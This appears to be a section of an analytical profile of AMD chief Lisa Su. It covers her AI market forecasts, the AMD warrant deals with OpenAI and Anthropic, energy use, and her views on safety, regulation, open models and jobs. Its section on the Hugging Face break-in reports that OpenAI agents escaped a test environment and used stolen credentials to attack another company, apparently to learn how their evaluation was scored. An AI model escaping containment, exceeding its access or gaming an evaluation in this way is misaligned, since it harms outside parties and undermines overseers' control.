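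In her January keynote, transcribed in Rev's *AMD at CES 2026* (2026), Su said that "we are just starting to realize the power of AI" and projected that the world's AI computing capacity would grow about a hundredfold in five years. This longer-term projection is less extravagant than it sounds. It requires capacity to grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, and Epoch AI (October 2026), in "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months", estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing at that rate. Su was in effect assuming that this pace would last until about 2031, but it has already slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023.

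### Her forecasts and the sales that followed

Su has put a dollar figure on this demand several times. The figures are hard to compare because AMD changed both the target year and the products it counted.

| Date of forecast | Amount | Target year | What AMD counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | $150 billion | 2027 | Data-centre AI accelerators |
| December 2023 | $400 billion | 2027 | Data-centre AI accelerators |
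| October 2024 | $500 billion | 2028 | Data-centre AI accelerators |
| September 2025 | $500 billion | 2028 or 2029 | Data-centre AI accelerators |
| November 2025 | $1 trillion | 2030 | Accelerators, ordinary processors and networking in data centres |
| July 2026 | $1.4 trillion | 2030 | Data-centre AI accelerators |
| July 2026 | $2 trillion | 2030 | The computing market as a whole |

The largest revision came within six months in 2023. AMD had first estimated that year's market at $30 billion and assumed it would grow 50% a year. In December it raised the starting point to $45 billion and the growth rate to 70%, as Wccftech's *AMD Nearly Triples 2027 AI Market Estimate* (2023) reported. With compounding, these changes nearly tripled the forecast for 2027. The new forecast seemed striking at the time, as the headline of Bloomberg's *AMD CEO Debuts Nvidia Chip Rival, Gives Eye-Popping Forecast*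 (2023) suggests.

Su's 2023 forecast now looks more likely to be too low than too high. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, about 93% of it from data centres (Xinhua, "Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth", November 2026). At that rate, Nvidia alone would take in roughly $430 billion a year from data centres, more than Su had forecast for all accelerator makers in 2027. The comparison is rough because Nvidia's figure includes networking equipment and ordinary processors, which the forecast left out, but excludes AMD's accelerators and those that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

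AMD's later figures are another check on these forecasts. Millward (2026), in *AMD Q2 Earnings*, reported that in August 2026 the company expected the accelerator market to grow by more than 55% a year to $1.4 trillion in 2030. That implies AMD put the 2025 market at no more than about $156 billion. The June 2023 forecast implied about $68 billion for 2025, and the December forecast about $134 billion.

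Su had an obvious interest in high forecasts, but hers have so far been too low. That is a good reason to take her views on demand seriously, but a weaker reason to trust the forecasts for 2030, which are very sensitive to the growth rate. If the market grows by 45% a year instead of 55%, it will reach about $1 trillion in 2030 rather than $1.4 trillion. AMD can also revise its estimates very quickly. In three months, it raised its 2030 forecast for the server processor market from just over $120 billion to $220 billion (Wang, 2026, *AMD says server CPU market to hit US$220B by 2030*). The company attributed the increase to the spread of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps and rely on ordinary processors for much of the work.

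Su was right about the market, but AMD has only a small part of it. Its data-centre revenue, which includes server processors as well as accelerators, was a record $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 8% of Nvidia's. Su expects the gap to narrow. In August she suggested that an estimate of about $30 billion for AMD's 2027 accelerator revenue might be too low (Wang, 2026, *AMD says US$30 billion estimate for 2027 Instinct revenue may be too low*).

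### Whether cheaper models reduce demand

The DeepSeek model that alarmed investors in January 2025 rivalled leading American models, and the company said it had used comparatively little compute to train it. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. If good models needed fewer chips, AI's importance would not guarantee strong chip sales.

Su answered on AMD's earnings call the following week. She argued that ways to train and run models with less infrastructure were good for the industry because they would let people use AI for more things. Economists know this pattern from nineteenth-century Britain, where more efficient steam engines made steam power cheaper and coal use rose as a result. The pattern does not always hold. When the cost of a task falls by 90%, total spending rises only if customers buy more than ten times as many tasks.

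The market for AI computing power grew despite fears that greater efficiency would shrink it, at least for the first two years. "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Sales of AI computing power grew 2.5-fold a year over much the same period, and Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to its November report.

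These figures are consistent with Su's explanation but don't prove it. Companies may have bought more chips because AI became cheaper to use, or because each feared falling behind its rivals in training the next model. The difference matters for her forecasts, since a race between a few rich companies could end much sooner than a broad rise in use.

### The bubble question and the OpenAI deal

In Taipei in October 2026, reporters asked Su about signs that model development was hitting limits and that the AI industry was in a bubble. "I don't really believe that," she replied, arguing that AI is useful and can help solve real problems, according to Newtalk's *科技領袖倡議放緩AI研發 蘇姿丰：創新與安全可並行* (2026). She had earlier called heavy spending on AI the "right gamble", according to Wccftech's *AMD CEO Lisa Su Speaks Out Against Fears Surrounding AI Investments*. Axios' *"Massive ten-year" AI boom is just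 starting, AMD CEO says* (2025) also quotes her on a "massive ten-year" boom.

A useful technology can still produce an investment bubble. Railways and the internet were enormously useful, but investors in both lost fortunes because they paid too much too early. Someone who fully agrees with Su about AI's importance can still think that AI companies are borrowing too much.

The Bank of England is concerned about AI borrowing. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this makes trouble in one area more likely to spread, according to "Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges" (Reuters, November 2026). Financing is circular when a supplier gives a customer money or shares that help the customer buy the supplier's products. AMD has done this with at least two of its largest customers.

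In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install, over several years, enough AMD accelerators to draw six gigawatts of electrical power. In return AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. It covers up to 160 million shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each, according to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026). OpenAI could buy them all for $1.6 million. It receives the right in stages as it installs the chips, and AMD's share price must also reach rising targets, up to $600.

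Scott (2026) reported in *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion In Stock* that the shares were worth about $72.6 billion by November 2026, and that Meta stood to acquire the same amount under a similar deal. That value implies a price of about $454 a share, so OpenAI could not yet have claimed the last block.

The warrant works like a discount that AMD's shareholders pay for. AMD has said each gigawatt should bring it revenue in the double-digit billions of dollars. If the figure is $20 billion, the whole order is worth $120 billion. At AMD's share price just before the announcement, about $165, the warrant was worth $26 billion, or 22% of the order. At the November 2026 price, it was worth about 60% of the order. American accounting rules require AMD to reduce its reported revenue by what the shares were worth when it granted them. The accounting effect of customer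 warrants was a main topic on AMD's November call, according to Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会：数据中心营收近乎翻倍 明年收入占比将破80%* (2026).

In AMD's defence, OpenAI earns no AMD shares until it installs the chips. If OpenAI ran out of money next year, AMD would lose the orders but keep the unearned shares, which is much safer than lending a customer cash. The danger is that OpenAI's orders support AMD's share price, and a high share price helps OpenAI pay for its orders, so a downturn would weaken both at once.

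AMD's agreement with Anthropic puts AMD's cash at risk. In July 2026, AMD agreed to supply Anthropic with two gigawatts of accelerators and to invest up to $5 billion in the company, according to *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* (James, 2026). The first gigawatt is due in the first half of 2027.

Most of the OpenAI deal has yet to be carried out. AMD began shipping the MI455X, the accelerator for the first stage, in volume in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI was among the first customers to run models on it. In November the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD capacity for six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). That is about 8% of the deal's six gigawatts, though the companies have not disclosed whether it counts towards the total. TensorWave had only 35 megawatts installed when it signed and will deliver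 none of the new capacity before 2027.

Customers plan to install roughly three gigawatts of AMD equipment in 2027. When an analyst asked whether they would have the financing and the land, Su said that AMD had "good visibility" into land and power and knew which data centres its chips were going to. In the answer Kovar quotes, she did not mention the financing, which would have concerned the Bank of England most.

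### Electricity

Three gigawatts running all year would use about 26 terawatt-hours of electricity, around 0.6% of what the United States consumes. In response to concerns about power, Su told the Senate that governments and companies should build more clean and affordable supply. She also says chips should do more work with each unit of energy.

AMD has a good record on energy efficiency. In 2021 it set a goal of making its accelerated servers for AI training and scientific computing 30 times as energy-efficient by 2025 as they had been in 2020. In June 2025 it announced that it had reached 38 times. AMD calculated this by dividing performance on standard arithmetic tests by the rated power of a server with four accelerators. Data centres rarely keep their chips as busy as those tests do, and they also need power for cooling, so their savings are probably smaller.

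AMD's next goal is to improve energy efficiency 20-fold between 2024 and 2030, now measured for a full rack of equipment. That is about 1.65 times a year, compared with just over 2 times a year under the previous goal. If AI computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, each year's new chips will draw about 50% more power than the previous year's, even if every chip improves as quickly as AMD intends. For training, Su's own figure of fivefold annual growth implies that electricity use would triple each year.

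## Safety, open models and human work

Su made her fullest known statement on the risks of AI in Taipei on 6 October 2026. Reporters asked her about calls to slow AI development from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose companies both buy AMD's accelerators. According to Newtalk, Su answered that the industry must, and can, both bring new technology to market quickly and make it safe. She accepted that any new technology can do harm and said a lot of work remained. She said companies should cooperate on safety and learn from each other while innovating as fast as possible in a fiercely competitive market.

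### Whether speed and safety go together

정 (2026), in *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법*, reported a speech in which Amodei stopped short of asking for a halt. He wanted companies to check their own practices first, then agree on industry standards, then extend them through international cooperation. He compared this to a carmaker that discovers a fault in its brakes. He also said that AI in current use delivered only 5% to 10% of its potential value, so companies could keep developing and selling it.

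Su and Amodei therefore agree on a good deal, but Su gave no rule for the hard case, in which a model is ready to sell before the company has finished testing it. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave one when he spoke after Amodei at the same event. He agreed with Su that speed and safety are compatible, but added that a company should not release a product until it has confirmed that the product is safe.

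Su's position assumes that companies can find dangers about as fast as they create them. This assumption has some support. Faster chips make testing cheaper, and researchers can study some faults only once a capable model exists. Commercial aviation also grew for decades while fatal crashes became rarer. But aviation had independent accident investigators and regulators who could ground aircraft, which is much more than cooperation between airlines.

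She also assumes that a company will take the time it needs even if its rivals don't. Suppose two companies each have a model that needs three more months of testing. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other, but if only one waits, it loses customers and some of the money for its next model. So each company has a reason to release early whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that both wait.

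Some people inside the industry think this is already happening. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). That is one person's judgment. In July, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies had asked for an international framework that could deliberately slow development (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). Even T.H. Tung, the chairman of the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron, who opposes a halt, compared the race to three sports cars speeding through city streets (Liao, 2026, *AI safety debate heats up*).

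Cooperation could remove the incentive to release early if companies could check on each other. A week before her Taipei remarks, Su attended a White House meeting at which President Trump favoured self-regulation over government rules (The New Indian Express, *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*, 2026). Companies there agreed to voluntary safety standards that include independent audits, according to Slashdot's *Trump Hosts AI CEOs to Discuss Safety Standards* (2026). Su called the meeting an important step and said that Trump's planned "Super Intelligence Force" would help companies coordinate. The audits are probably the most useful part, since a company that knows its rival is testing properly has less reason to cut its own tests short. However, because the standards are voluntary, a company can abandon them when doing so is most profitable.

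Agreement between countries would be harder still. Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it an American containment strategy (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties.

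Su has a financial interest in this question, since slower development would probably reduce chip orders. The effect might be smaller than it seems, because AMD estimates that most AI computing capacity now runs finished models, and a slowdown in training new ones would not directly affect that use.

In the sources consulted, Su does not discuss humans losing control of AI or a catastrophe like the human extinction that Coxon feared, though she may have done so elsewhere. Her claim that companies can have both speed and safety is easiest to defend for faults they can correct after release, and they might not be able to correct a loss of control.

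### Standards without prior approval

Su has been clearer about regulation. At the Senate hearing in May 2025, Maria Cantwell asked the witnesses whether America needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to set AI standards. Altman said it could be helpful but wasn't necessary. Su said "Yes", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's record. Cantwell went on to compare the standards to the shared protocols that helped the internet grow, so Su's answer does not show that she wanted safety limits.

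Ted Cruz then asked how harmful it would be to adopt a "heavy handed prior approval" process like the European Union's. Altman called the idea "disastrous", and Su agreed. Altman later said that OpenAI often launched new features in Europe months late. Su never said what she thought of a narrower rule, such as mandatory tests for only the few most capable models.

Cruz ended by asking whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" on state AI laws, or another form of federal preemption. Su said she would appreciate an "aligned Federal approach" with thoughtful regulation. She was supporting one set of national rules, but she didn't endorse the ten-year period. Her praise for the White House meeting in 2026 fits these earlier answers, since voluntary audits don't require government approval before release.

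### Three things called "open"

Su told the Senate that open ecosystems encourage innovation, give customers more choice, improve security through transparency and reduce dependence on any one supplier. She made these arguments for hardware, software and models together, but they do not work equally well for all three.

Open hardware standards let equipment from different makers work together, so a data centre could connect AMD's accelerators with another company's networking equipment. Open-source software is code that anyone can read and change. AMD publishes the code of ROCm, the software that programmers use to run AI on its accelerators, while Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA, is proprietary and made for Nvidia's chips. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify.

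| Su's argument | Hardware standards | Open-source software | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Strong: buyers can mix suppliers | Strong if programs run on several makers' chips | Strong: users can choose where to run the model |
| Transparency | Weak: a shared connector reveals little about a chip's design | Strong: programmers can read the code | Partial: researchers can test the model, but its parameters are hard to interpret |
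| Security | Less dependence on one supplier | More people can find and fix flaws | Helps defenders and attackers |
| Less concentrated power | More companies can sell chips | Weakens the hold of CUDA | More companies can use AI, but few can afford to train the best models |

ROCm is the best evidence for Su's position. AMD's *The Importance of Open Ecosystems for Agentic AI Deployment* (2026) explains that ROCm supports PyTorch and TensorFlow, the common tools for building AI models, so customers can move a model between systems without retraining it. Moving a model still takes work when programmers have tuned their code closely to Nvidia's chips.

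AMD also releases its own small AI models, along with their weights, training data and code. AMD's *Building Trust Through Open Innovation* (2025) argues that this openness supports safety and gives some test results. One model has 1.2 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. AMD gave it extra training on human preferences to make its answers safer and more accurate. Its truthfulness score rose from 37.45 to 40.06, but its toxicity score, where lower is better, got slightly worse, from 39.04 to 39.68.

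Publishing a partly unflattering result is a point in favour of openness. However, the published benchmarks cover hate speech, social bias and common falsehoods, not whether a model could help with a cyberattack. That omission hardly matters for a model this small, but it matters a lot for the most capable open-weight models.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a controlled environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The models used stolen credentials during a security evaluation run by OpenAI, according to Techstrong TV's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Breach, Google's New Gemini Lineup, and AMD's Anthropic Mega-Deal*. The evaluator METR found in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) that about 700 AI agents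 had joined the attack. Because the harm happened during a test, the incident weakens the case that more testing is enough to make fast development safe.

Hugging Face used an open model from a Chinese company to contain a security breach. The White House was then considering a ban on foreign open-source software, and reporters asked Su about the controversy at AMD's annual AI event that week. "I think open source is a great thing," she said, explaining that it gives people transparency and control (Herrera, 2026, *AMD's Lisa Su defends open-source AI following Hugging Face security breach*). She said that open models had a significant place and that the industry had to "manage all pieces of that".

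The episode supports her point about control. A company that runs its own copy of a model can use it in an emergency without getting another company's permission or sending details of the attack to anyone else. The attack also came from OpenAI's own agents, so keeping a model's weights private doesn't guarantee safety. But OpenAI could shut its agents down, whereas nobody could shut down every copy of an equally capable model that thousands of people had downloaded.

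The main argument against releasing the weights of very capable models is that the company can no longer block a user or correct a fault for everyone at once. It can publish a safer version, but someone who wants the dangerous one will keep it. With ordinary open-source software, users usually want the repair.

People can also alter an open model, either to remove harmful behaviour or to make it stop refusing dangerous requests. Brad Smith of Microsoft told the Senate that his company had altered DeepSeek's open model to remove harmful behaviour. Altman, who generally supports open-weight models, said at the hearing that they make it impossible to stop people from generating deepfakes, because so many capable models will be "floating around".

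Vamsi Boppana, AMD's senior vice president of AI, suggested to Herrera that the open community could add guardrails and certify models itself, without government regulation. That might help an honest user choose a model, but it does little to stop someone from changing the model after it is certified. Developers can reduce the danger by leaving hazardous material out of the training data, or by testing a model thoroughly before deciding whether to release its weights. Su's defence of open models would be stronger if she said which test results should stop a release.

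### Openness as a challenger's strategy

AMD would have good reasons to promote openness even if it had no effect on safety, because shared standards and portable software make it easier for Nvidia's customers to switch. An analyst told Fortune (2025) that a second chip supplier would give OpenAI more power to negotiate prices. Su's argument about choice is therefore true, and it also strongly serves AMD's commercial interests.

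AMD's acquisitions suggest that openness is only part of its strategy. In 2022 it bought Xilinx, which makes reprogrammable chips, and the networking company Pensando. It then bought Silo AI, a Finnish developer of AI models, for about $665 million in 2024, and ZT Systems, which designs racks of servers, for about $4.9 billion in 2025. These purchases helped AMD move from selling separate chips to selling whole systems such as Helios, its first complete rack for training and running the largest models.

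In September 2026 AMD announced its purchase of World Labs for $8.2 billion. World Labs trains models on video and similar data to predict how objects move, which is useful for robots. Its co-founder Fei-Fei Li will become AMD's chief scientist and report directly to Su (Hinchliffe, 2026, *With AMD's $8.2 billion World Labs deal*). Nvidia is working on similar technology.

Su told reporters in Taipei that AMD was innovating at every level, from hardware to models, and that future models would need much closer integration of hardware and software. Two months earlier, AMD had warned customers that vertical integration, where one company supplies every layer, can become "a liability" as their use of AI grows. The two positions are compatible if AMD keeps each layer open to competitors' products. But AMD will have more reason to favour its own products if it gains a market share like Nvidia's.

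### Who chooses the problems

In June 2026 Su said that AI "can't decide which problems are worth solving", arguing that important decisions still need human judgment (Okemwa, 2026, *AMD's CEO says AI isn't smart enough to decide*).

That year's results in mathematics are a good test, because AI solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026). "Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2" (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes a proof that settled how quickly computers can multiply very large tables of numbers.

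People had chosen both problems long before OpenAI's agents solved them. The Clay Mathematics Institute put Navier–Stokes on its list of million-dollar prize problems in 2000, and mathematicians have studied the multiplication question since 1969. The results are consistent with Su's claim, but they are weak evidence for it because OpenAI gave its agents problems that everyone already considered important, so the agents did not have to find new ones.

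Solving a large problem also involves choosing many smaller ones. A mathematician has to decide which intermediate results are worth trying to prove, and the agents must have made many decisions of this kind. Making these choices for a goal someone else has set is easier than judging whether the goal is worthwhile, but it is a large part of what people mean by good judgment in research.

The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case for Su. METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation. OpenAI had not asked them to break into another company to find out, so in a sense they had decided for themselves that this was a problem worth solving. Su's remark is more convincing as a view about who should make such decisions than as a claim about what AI can do.

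It is also only partly reassuring about jobs. If people choose the problems and AI does most of the solving, society may need far fewer people for each problem. Senator Gary Peters recalled at the hearing that Altman had once told him AI could eliminate 70% of jobs or more. Altman replied that AI differed from earlier technological revolutions in how fast the change could come. Su, sitting beside him, spoke about work mainly in terms of America's shortage of engineers.

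### Engineers and immigration

Su told the Senate that AMD used AI "extensively" in designing its chips. She said AI shortened the process and made it more efficient, but she gave no figures. In July 2026 AMD announced that it would also introduce Anthropic's Claude across its software and engineering teams.

She still wanted more engineers. When Senator Andy Kim asked her to grade how well America develops talent, she gave no grade but said the country had the smartest engineers and needed more people to develop hardware, software and applications. This can be consistent with using AI to design chips, because if each design takes less work, a company may produce more designs and keep hiring. That depends on how much of the work AI takes over, and Su was speaking in May 2025, before the following year's large advances in AI agents.

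In her written statement, Su asked for more science education, retraining programmes, and incentives for companies to do their most important AI research in the United States. She also wanted immigration policies that attract and retain the best AI researchers, and told Kim that this included international students. Su and Li, who was born in China, moved to America before they were adults.

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on many new petitions for H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreign workers.
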